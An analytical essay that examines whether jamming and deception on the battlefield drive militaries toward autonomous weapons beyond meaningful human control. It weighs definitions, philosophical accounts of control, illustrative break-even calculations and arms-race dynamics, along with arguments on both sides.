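# Do battlefield countermeasures push militaries toward less controllable autonomous weapons?

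## The argument and the terms it depends on

According to one argument, battlefield countermeasures will push militaries toward weapons that adapt on their own, and people will then lose meaningful control over the use of force. A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to make a weapon fail, such as jamming its radio link, faking satellite navigation signals, supplying false data, or using decoys or camouflage. Under United States policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Militaries have owned such systems for decades. These weapons have drawn new attention because armies now fight with small drones, many of which pilots fly by radio, and enemies jam the signals.

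Suppose a pilot is flying a small armed drone at a military vehicle. A few hundred metres out, an enemy transmitter jams the video signal and the pilot's screen goes blank. If the drone has no software for this situation, it crashes. If the pilot had already locked a tracker onto the vehicle, the drone can continue and hit it. If the drone carries recognition software, and its owners allow it to attack based on that software alone, it can search for another vehicle of the same kind. A more capable drone could leave the jammed area, approach from another side, switch to a better target, or change how it recognises vehicles after a decoy has fooled it once.

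Some weapons already in service can keep operating after losing contact with their operators. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a munition that circles until its operator picks a target, could keep pursuing that target after the data link failed. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, although operators still picked the targets on their screens.

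### Five steps from jamming to lost control

The argument runs as follows.

1. Jamming removes the operator. A pilot who can neither see nor steer cannot direct the strike, so software has to take over at least the end of the flight.
2. An enemy can fool the software that takes over. Recognition software can misread a decoy, a camouflaged vehicle or a pattern that someone has computed to confuse it.
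3. Only a weapon that adapts by itself can keep up with an enemy who adapts. Any fixed defence against known tricks fails against the next one.
4. A weapon that adapts by itself is less controllable, because the people who tested it and launched it no longer know what it will do.
5. Competition makes militaries accept this, whatever their rules say, because the side that holds back expects to lose.

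The conclusion requires all five claims, but a reader who accepts only that jamming cuts off the operator should still expect more drones that complete attacks on their own.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, especially the words "by itself". Armies have always countered new tricks with new tricks, and people usually devised them. If programmers can retrain a recogniser overnight and load it onto the next day's drones, the force adapts even though each drone's software stays fixed in flight. Step 4 also makes a comparison that its proponents have to spell out, because nobody can call back an artillery shell either.

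American officials have said things close to step 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that senior defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The administration complains in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, that competitors use sophisticated autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Still, wanting to match a rival's autonomy does not commit a government to fielding weapons that nobody can correct, and the same memorandum requires controllable systems.

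People who discuss the argument often confuse two ways of losing control. Jamming cuts the radio link to a weapon that may be very simple. Adaptation, if step 4 is right, leaves people unable to predict or correct what a weapon does. When a drone has locked onto a target and lost its radio link, its crew cannot recall it but knows quite well what it will do in its last ten seconds. The operator of an adaptive drone could have a perfect link and still be unable to tell what it will do next. Evidence that jamming has cut many links is therefore little help in judging whether weapons have become unpredictable.

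### Four levels of autonomy

The drone's possible responses correspond to four levels of autonomy. Under *remote control*, a person steers the weapon until impact, and the attack normally fails if the link is lost.

Under *terminal guidance*, onboard software steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy directive, classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator keeps the decision about which targets to engage. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Crews firing these missiles have to rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets in its field of view, so a person's choice of target may not fully determine what the weapon hits.

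*Machine target selection* means that the weapon itself picks which object to strike, within an area and a target class (a kind of object, such as tanks) that people set beforehand. The clearest example is an old and rather crude technology, artillery munitions such as the SMArt 155. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, describes them in its briefing *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A commander chooses the area and has no further say. The munition's sensors search that area for anything that matches stored parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition attacks the first match. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match.

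The boundary between terminal guidance and machine target selection is not always clear. Under American policy, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting a general class of target, or even a particular model of tank, is not enough. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

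*Adaptive agency* is the ability to change plans, tactics or learned behaviour during use, in ways nobody specified beforehand. It comes in degrees. A route planner that picks a new path around a jammer, inside a fixed area and under fixed rules, adapts only within bounds that its engineers can test. Adaptive agency is open-ended when the possible changes have no fixed limit, as with a weapon that could develop new tactics or revise its criteria for recognising targets.

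Remote control, terminal guidance and machine target selection do not require open-ended agency. The SMArt 155 works from fixed parameters, and Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar transmitters without an operator in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence reports that a Russian drone, the V2U, picks its own targets where jamming has cut off radio control. That report is evidence of machine target selection, but it doesn't establish whether the drone adapts. Adaptive agency can also exist outside a munition. Scale AI uses "agentic warfare" to describe software agents that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions to assist commanders, and Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's scheme.

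That gap arises because the American categories, as the Congressional Research Service explains, rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A drone that devises its own way past air defences to reach a vehicle its operator chose could therefore count as semi-autonomous, while an artillery munition with a heat sensor and no capacity to learn could count as autonomous.

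### Human in, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms also classifies weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

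The same hardware can occupy different positions. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. Jamming can also change a weapon's position against its owner's wishes. The operator supervises the weapon over a communications link, and when the link fails, an operator who was on the loop is out of it, unless the weapon was designed to stop. Similarly, the Department of Defense requires a weapon to break off or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and under effective jamming it can only break off.

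A person's position relative to the loop also reveals little about what they contribute. Article 36 gave the example of an operator who is in the loop but only presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly notes that a supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

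### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of the concern that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. In *Killer Robots* (April 2013), the organisation Article 36 called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. That November it put the idea to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Many states welcomed the phrase at an expert meeting in May 2014, while others wanted more work on it, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR also noted that people had begun to use the phrase without saying what should be controlled, so it could refer to individual attacks, weapons, or certain functions of weapons. It also asked how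 anyone could exercise such control once an enemy had jammed the link to the weapon.

Article 36 had already given a partial answer that does not depend on radio. A commander can exercise control before launch by limiting the weapon to a small, fixed area and a short time window. Within those limits, the commander can be expected to know what else the weapon might hit. This control weakens as areas grow and flights lengthen, which Article 36 feared would happen as sensors improved.

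States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The paper proposes replacing control with command, as when an officer states the intent and the acceptable risk and leaves execution to subordinates.

Philosophers have been more exact about meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

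Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The test is counterfactual, so the system must be one that would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and would change its behaviour if the commander's reasons changed. A system can do well in trials and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was responding to snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

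Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. This condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits exactly but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

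Neither condition requires a live radio link. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics who insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the moment it happens, because in their view a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. But they judged that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. An attack can also be under control in their sense and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has such control, and is culpable for that reason.

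The two conditions, tracking and tracing, help separate the effects of countermeasures from those of adaptation in the five-step argument. A decoy or printed pattern that fools a recogniser breaks tracking because the weapon no longer responds to what the object is. This can happen to a fixed, simple weapon, so countermeasures can damage meaningful control without any adaptive agency. A weapon that learned to recognise the decoy would, in that respect, track better. Adaptation more directly threatens tracing, since the people who understood the weapon at launch may not understand it after it has changed.

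*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, and distal reasons, which lie further from the action. Tracking can also fail when a system follows the proximal reason perfectly but not the distal one. If a pilot marks a vehicle and the crew climbs out with their hands up a few seconds later, a drone that keeps homing in on the vehicle is still doing what the pilot wanted when marking it, but it no longer serves the commander's wider aim of fighting lawfully.

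The U.S. Department of Defense instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, as a 2018 government paper explained, no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. A commander who sends a weapon that selects its own targets into a jammed area may therefore meet the American standard by exercising judgment before launch. Article 36 calls for control over each individual attack, which is harder to show if the weapon makes several strikes. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the same launch could pass or fail depending on how well the weapon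 distinguishes legitimate targets and how well someone understands it.

### Robustness and controllability

The argument depends on the assumption that making a weapon more resistant to countermeasures makes it less controllable. The White House defines both qualities in its June 2026 memorandum. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed.

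Robustness is about how well a machine performs, and controllability is about what people can observe and change, so the two definitions are compatible. A drone that trails an optical fibre instead of using radio is robust against jamming and leaves its pilot in full control. A radio drone that crashes when it loses its signal is neither robust nor, from that moment, controllable. The memorandum requires military AI to be both robust and controllable. So does the Department of Defense, which wants systems robust enough to minimize failures, including those caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, and requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate system functions. These requirements don't prove that engineers can deliver both qualities together.

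The definition of controllability also doesn't specify when people must be able to correct a weapon. If they must be able to do so in flight, no fire-and-forget missile is controllable. If it is enough to study one day's strikes and change the software before the next day's, a force can be quite controllable even when its drones fly the last kilometre without a link. Under this second interpretation, jamming does limited damage to controllability, though it may also cut off the video operators need to learn what the drone hit.

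Anyone who claims that robustness and control conflict therefore has to explain how whatever makes a weapon robust also stops people from monitoring or correcting it. In a single radio-controlled flight, operators send corrections over the channel that the enemy attacks, so a weapon that can fly without that channel can also keep flying when its operators would have recalled it. Adaptation would need a different mechanism, such as behaviour changing faster than people can test it, or in ways that nobody can later find in the software.

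## The case that countermeasures drive out human control

Dust, fog and bad light make machines fail at random, but an enemy makes them fail on purpose and repeats whatever worked. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), Alexander Kott, a scientist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, imagined a battlefield crowded with networked sensors, robots and munitions. He saw its "strategically and not randomly dangerous" nature as a key reason these machines would need far more intelligence than the AI of the time could offer.

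Suppose a drone's recognition software fails in one of every hundred conditions that its engineers try. When no one is trying to defeat it, the drone fails about 1 percent of the time. But an enemy who discovers the condition that causes the failure can reproduce it on every flight, so the drone fails nearly always. Average performance in testing therefore does not reliably predict performance in war.

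Kott expected the enemy to shoot at the machines, jam their communications, feed them misleading information and, perhaps most dangerously, plant malware on them. Machines that cannot reason about such an opponent "will not survive long enough to be useful." They would also have to learn how others on the battlefield behave during operations, because no assumption loaded beforehand would hold for long. This learning would have to run on small onboard computers with little electrical power, since the enemy would interfere with any link to larger computers elsewhere. Kott thought people would find some of the machines' actions inexplicable, and would either lose direct control or keep it only for decisions about specific destructive actions.

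A year later, in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) discussed in more detail how the learning might work. They thought it undesirable for a machine to enter a new environment with fixed notions of how to perceive and act. They proposed meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly, perhaps in a single step, instead of training it to do one task. This is about as close as the early literature comes to recommending open-ended, autonomous adaptation as a response to an enemy. Before launch, testers could examine how such a machine learns, but not most of what it will have learned by the time it acts.

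Kott did not conclude that people would lose control of weapons. Both papers assume that munitions will stay under human control because combatants will comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", though both papers also say that nobody can predict what other countries will decide. Their remark that "human control is often impossible" concerns software agents that hunt malware on friendly computers. Those agents may delete or quarantine programs only on the computer where they reside.

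### From lost links to machines that decide

In *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (2024), Clayton Swope goes further than Kott. Swope, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, welcomes the outcome that most people who hold this view fear.

Swope grants that militaries have many remedies for jamming, including more resistant signals, munitions that home in on jammers, large satellite constellations and navigation by camera. But jamming and its remedies keep overtaking each other, and "what works one week might be obsolete the next." A commander therefore can't count on controlling a drone from one mission to the next. Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can keep fighting and win, whereas remotely operated machines stop working. Swope concludes that the military will eventually need machines that decide for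 themselves what to destroy and whom to kill in ambiguous conditions.

This argument depends heavily on the comparison with soldiers. A soldier who is out of contact reinterprets the order when the situation changes. Terminal guidance only steers a machine into a chosen vehicle, so it falls well short if the goal is to replace what the soldier does.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes a similar goal. It calls the operator link the "one critical weakness" of today's unmanned systems. Bondar and Mande think a future system should receive an objective and work out the rest, including its route, how to navigate without GPS, which object is the target and how to strike it. They write that nobody has yet fielded such autonomy from end to end, although they think Russia has come closest.

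Others present the same development as a warning. The RNT Foundation, which lobbies for navigation that survives interference, reposted a LinkedIn commentary on the Chernika-2 drone under the title *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026). (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation.) The commentator argues that by perfecting jamming, defenders speed up the development of weapons with the human "completely out of the loop."

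The example supports only part of that claim. According to the commentary, the drone compares the ground below with stored satellite maps and locks onto its target visually at the end of the flight. The visual lock is terminal guidance, so a person could still have chosen the target.

### Lost links, speed and too few operators

Writers on autonomous weapons tend to discuss several pressures toward autonomy without separating them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists less reliance on human operators, resistance to jamming and faster decisions among the benefits AI drones could bring Russia and Ukraine. Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, mention superhuman speed and severed operator links in a single sentence. Of these pressures, only the loss of operator links comes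 directly from countermeasures.

**Lost links.** American planners now expect to lose contact with their machines routinely. In an Atlantic Council report, *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume they will have poor or no connectivity in most future operations.

As interference weakens a drone's communications link, humans lose the ability to pilot it well before they lose the choice of target. In 2018 the defence reporter Kelsey Atherton described CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to let drones work as a group where interference makes remote piloting impossible. Its developers had to assume that the drones could send no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Atherton that this might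 carry a snapshot of a military object every other second. That is too little to fly a drone, but it might be enough for a commander to approve or refuse a target.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the arms-control scholars Altmann and Sauer accept that a weapon without a communications link is less vulnerable to disruption and hijacking, but they consider it "much more" important that it avoids the delay between an operator's command and the machine's response. An enemy with faster weapons would therefore create pressure to remove the operator's link even if it never jammed anything.

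Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, because crews cannot react in time. Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare, but he conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider that limit. Scharre, in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, compared the danger to automated stock trading, where algorithms have set off crashes within moments. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices swing too far, but armies at war have no similar way to pause.

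In this respect speed threatens control more than jamming does, because even a perfect link doesn't help an operator who is too slow to use it. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how the human role might shrink. The system offers a ranked list of options, and its first choice is usually right. Under time pressure, the operator starts to pick the top option by habit, without evaluating it. The system's success then creates pressure for more automation, so the operator becomes a supervisor and eventually just stands by to use a kill switch. This can happen even if no enemy interferes with the link.

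**Militaries have too few drone operators.** Bondar and Mande at CSIS count three to six people for each first-person-view drone that hits a target: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to make the decision. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that ten thousand remotely piloted drones need ten thousand pilots, whereas one person could launch a hundred autonomous ones. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, while pilots take time to train.

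Jamming makes the shortage of drone crews worse, because a crew that loses its drone to interference has also wasted its time. But an army would still run short of crews even if its links could not be broken.

The three pressures also have different remedies. Controlling a drone through an optical fibre reduces the pressure from lost links but does nothing about the shortage of pilots. So an army's purchase of more autonomous weapons doesn't by itself show that jamming was the reason.

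### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when jamming makes self-guidance worthwhile. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from combat.

Suppose an operator-guided drone hits its target with probability p_h as long as the enemy does not jam its link, and always misses if the enemy does. The enemy jams a share j of flights. The drone's overall chance of a hit is then p_h(1 − j). A self-guided drone ignores the radio and hits with probability p_a in either case. Self-guidance wins when

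p_a > p_h(1 − j), which rearranges to j > 1 − p_a/p_h.

With p_h = 0.6 and p_a = 0.3, the break-even point is j = 0.5, so a self-guided drone half as accurate as one flown by a good pilot becomes the better weapon once the enemy jams more than half of flights.

Better software lowers the threshold. If p_a rises to 0.45, self-guidance works better than a pilot above 25 percent jamming, and if the software matches the pilot, it works better with any jamming. Real gains may be large. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

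The rule compares fully human-controlled drones with fully autonomous ones, but an army can also build a drone that its operator controls while the link works and that guides itself when the link fails. Such a drone hits with probability p_h(1 − j) + p_a·j. The table gives expected hits per hundred drones, again with p_h = 0.6 and p_a = 0.3.

| Share of flights jammed | Operator only | Self-guided only | Operator, with self-guidance as backup |
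|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 30 | 54 |
| 40% | 36 | 30 | 48 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 60% | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| 80% | 12 | 30 | 36 |

As long as pilots are more accurate than software, a piloted drone with self-guidance as a backup outperforms a purely self-guided one at any level of jamming below 100 percent. Jamming alone therefore gives an army a reason to add self-guidance, but not to remove the operator from flights whose link still works.

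The shortage of operators does provide such a reason. Suppose a crew can launch three self-guided drones in the time it takes to fly one by hand. Without jamming, the crew can expect 0.9 hits from the three self-guided drones and 0.6 from the hand-flown one. If drones are cheap and crews are scarce, the army will prefer the self-guided drones even when there is no jamming.

The calculation also counts hits but leaves out what else the drone might strike, so an army that cares about civilians or its own troops should demand more than the break-even point. It treats p_a as fixed, although an enemy can lower it with decoys.

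### How a race could feed itself

Autonomy is a response to jamming, but it also encourages more jamming. Jamming often causes problems for the side that does it, because its own drones need the radio spectrum too. Swope notes that this restraint weakens once a military has autonomous weapons. With such weapons, Russia and China would probably become more willing to jam as much of the spectrum as possible, because they would no longer need it for the tactical fight.

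Using the numbers in the table, suppose two armies fly operator-only drones, and jamming cuts the operator's link on 40 percent of each side's flights. Each army gets 36 hits per hundred drones. The first army adds self-guidance as a backup and rises to 48. Jamming now hurts the first army less than its rival, so it jams more heavily, until both sides lose 60 percent of their links. The first army's hits fall to 42 and the rival's to 24, which widens the first army's lead from 12 to 18. The rival then adds the same backup and also reaches 42.

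The lead has disappeared, and each army now suffers more hits than at the start. Of every 42 hits, 18 come from drones that nobody could steer or recall at the end. Neither army can give up its backup alone, because it would then land only 24 hits to the other side's 42. Both may have preferred the original situation, but they could return to it only by acting together.

Altmann and Sauer reach a similar conclusion from the history of the Cold War. They quote the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in 1985 called a deployment destabilising if it is likely to provoke a response that provokes a still larger deployment. They argue that rivals speed up the race by watching each other's progress and speculating about whatever they can't see. They also expect autonomous weapons to spread more easily than nuclear ones, because civilian industry already produces much of the technology and building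 them requires no rare materials. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on such weapons, promotes Altmann and Sauer's article and its warnings about proliferation and escalation.

Speculation matters because a state may react to a weapon that doesn't exist. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a disputed report of an autonomous weapon test. The report originated with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The journal argues that even a misunderstood claim can shape doctrine and procurement long before anyone has settled the facts. In the two-army example, a false rumour that the rival had already added a backup could have led the first army to add its own, and the rest would have followed in the same way.

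In an interview for The Cipher Brief's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre called an arms race a failure of collective action among countries that fear what others are doing. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) wrote that the competition would most likely end in war "at machine speed and beyond human control." Feldman and colleagues regard fully automated, always-on systems as inevitable unless a treaty prevents them. They would prefer regulation and prohibition, but say the United States would be foolish not to research these weapons while others do. Their position shows how people who dislike the outcome can still find reasons to contribute to it.

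Some of the warnings have little to do with jamming. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that starts a war, which makes starting one politically easier. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* traces the race for autonomous weapons to the mid-2000s, when the US Department of Defense signalled its intent to develop them for every branch of the armed forces. If that history is right, the race began well before small drones and their jammers dominated a battlefield.

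"Inevitable" is also stronger than the reasoning supports. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than people could intervene, which gives militaries a self-interested reason to keep humans involved in decisions to attack. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield", but he thought the shift to warfare at machine speed might take several decades and that militaries had choices about how to use the technology.

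### From self-guidance to open-ended agency

The break-even rule and the race both lead to weapons that can finish an attack without a radio link. Terminal guidance is enough for that. To show that countermeasures also lead to open-ended agency, proponents must establish two further steps, which they have argued for much less carefully.

One step in the argument is the move from drones that guide themselves to drones that select their own targets. In the Cipher Brief interview, Scharre said a combat drone that loses contact could fly home, continue surveillance or strike fixed targets that people had planned in advance, as a cruise missile does. It could also attack a new target that nobody had authorised. Only this last option lets the machine choose the target. Jamming makes that option attractive when targets move and the jammed area is so wide that operators lose the link before they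 can see a target. The military has less to gain from it when operators can lock onto a vehicle before losing the link.

The other step is from machine target selection to adaptation. Matthew Corbett, a US Army lieutenant colonel writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, shows how much a drone could do without that step. Corbett starts from a problem much like Swope's. The link between drone and operator is vulnerable to jamming, but autonomous drones with rigid mission plans cannot adjust when the mission changes. Corbett proposes giving drones a version of "commander's intent", the statement of goals and key tasks that lets soldiers carry on when they lose contact with headquarters.

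In Corbett's example, jamming cuts the link between several reconnaissance drones and their operators, and the drones fall back on tasks loaded before launch. Each flies to a series of preset areas, navigating by motion sensors and its own map of the surroundings, and scans for objects on a ranked target list. When it finds one, it estimates the coordinates and heads back toward its operator until the link returns and it can report. The drone adapts to a changed situation, but people have specified the areas, the targets and the fallback. Corbett recommends "specific, close-ended tasks" because they keep people involved in decisions to kill.

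The argument applies to a design like this only if the enemy is strategic, in Kott's sense, and can study the fixed target list and fixed recogniser. Feldman and colleagues point out that an opponent can download a public AI model and search it for weaknesses at leisure, and that retraining the model for military use changes only a small part of it, so the weaknesses probably remain. If thousands of drones share one model, a single trick could defeat them all. Feldman and colleagues suggest fielding diverse models, including some with network structures that an adversary cannot predict. They also describe a tension between systems that predictably do the right thing and systems that respond well to unpredictable conditions.

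The most promising argument that countermeasures lead to lost control is that they give militaries a reason to want unpredictable weapons. But an army can still know how a weapon will behave when the enemy does not. For example, it could test ten different target recognisers and load one at random onto each drone. The army would know how all ten behave, even though the enemy would not know which one it faced.

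The case therefore depends on showing that variety and frequent updates by people cannot keep up with countermeasures, so that the weapon must revise itself in flight. This is hardest to show for the cheap one-way drone, which has only minutes to learn and loses what it learned when it explodes, unless it can transmit the information over the link that the enemy is jamming. A long-lived vehicle or a group of drones that share information would benefit more from learning during use.

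Kott and Stump wrote that robustness against deception would come from engineering that treats learning as one part of a larger system, with other models and other kinds of data to check its conclusions, rather than from learning alone. They also hoped that engineers would eventually recover the ability to prove formally that such systems behave correctly. These checks and proofs would give people more ways to understand an adaptive weapon, so anyone who uses Kott's premise to predict a loss of control must also explain why armies would field the learning without the checks.

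## The case that human control survives countermeasures

People who reject the five-step argument mostly accept that jamming is severe but dispute what follows from it. Some think a protected link or a little onboard steering is enough to preserve human control. Others expect armies to distrust any weapon an enemy can fool, and therefore to keep people involved. Still others say people exercise control before launch, when jamming cannot interfere. Each reply could hold even if the other two failed.

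### Narrow fixes for jamming

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the company A19Lab and used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that Ukrainian firms worked mainly on software to steer small drones over the "last mile", while Russia got far better results with a simpler remedy, attaching optical fibres to its drones and scaling up production. Bohdan, a soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. Responsible Statecraft cites the fibre drones in questioning the reliability of the AI-powered forces that military planners want, because those forces also depend on secure communications.

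The software has since improved. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI terminal guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and has "largely solved" the jamming problem. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report for a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes pilots who still fly by hand while neural networks recognise objects and steer the final stretch. It adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Goncharuk and Trench Art favour different fixes, but in both a person chooses which vehicle to attack and the drone never has to devise a plan.

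Terminal guidance requires the pilot to find the target before losing the link. Suppose a drone's camera shows a vehicle clearly from 1 kilometre away, but jamming begins 5 kilometres from it. At 100 kilometres per hour, the drone flies for almost two and a half minutes with neither a link nor a clear view of the target. It can head for the vehicle's last known position, but if the vehicle has moved, the drone has to search for it or fail. This gives the enemy a reason to jam a wider area. A fibre-optic cable would keep the pilot connected, but only within the cable's range and while it stays intact.

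Terminal guidance may also be a short step from machine target selection. Michael Horowitz told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Ukraine's last-mile drones may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. A drone with such a library could also use it to look for a second vehicle after losing the first, and only its owner's settings would prevent this.

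This is a good objection to the claim that narrow fixes will always leave the choice of target to a person. But it doesn't show that drones need adaptive agency, since a drone can search for targets using a fixed library. The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to modify and retrain their models for new or complex environments.

### Why armies might distrust a weapon that an enemy can fool

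Horowitz also thinks that military self-interest favours caution. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider. Unreliable weapons may get the people who use them killed. Horowitz is therefore not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm, and worries more about senior leaders who trust AI tools too much when those tools recommend courses of action.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. But the article is mainly about nuclear forces, where a single false alarm could start a war. A cheap drone that fails half the time may still be worth buying, so militaries have less incentive to insist on reliability in drones.

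Deception gives armies another reason for caution. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that enemies will use false data and misleading inputs to turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". It adds that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce wrong results with high confidence in another, and that operators may not notice in time.

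*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that ground combat in particular requires a person to be involved in the decision to kill, because the enemy deliberately hides among civilians. A child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter.

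Ramos's experience complicates the case. During a long firefight in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to make the decision. Since people make such mistakes even with good information, the argument for keeping them in control holds only if an enemy finds it harder to fool a person than a machine.

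Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, cites Anduril's Altius drones and the early Switchblade 600 as weapons fielded with less autonomy than their technology allows. Tan says the Altius could carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators reportedly approve each engagement. The Switchblade's operators did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive.

The Altius is a better example than the Switchblade because its operators keep a decision that the machine could make, whereas a person chooses the Switchblade's target either way. Tan observes that such restraint often comes from technical limits. That fits Horowitz's account of military incentives, but it suggests that the restraint could disappear as the technology improves. Horowitz told Schneider that the ethical objections become unpersuasive if an autonomous weapon hits its target more reliably than a tired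 soldier and a human remains accountable.

### Deception in the break-even rule

The break-even rule for jamming can show how much deception matters. In its basic form, self-guidance beats an operator when the share of jammed flights, j, exceeds 1 − p_a/p_h, where p_a and p_h are the hit rates of a self-guided drone and of an operator with a working link. Now suppose the enemy fools the drone's recogniser with probability d. The self-guided hit rate falls to (1 − d)p_a, so self-guidance wins only when

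j > 1 − (1 − d)p_a/p_h.

If the enemy fools the recogniser half the time (d = 0.5), the threshold rises from 50 percent to 75 percent, using the same invented values as before (p_h = 0.6 and p_a = 0.3). More jamming therefore gives the army a reason to rely on software, while more deception gives it a reason to rely on pilots.

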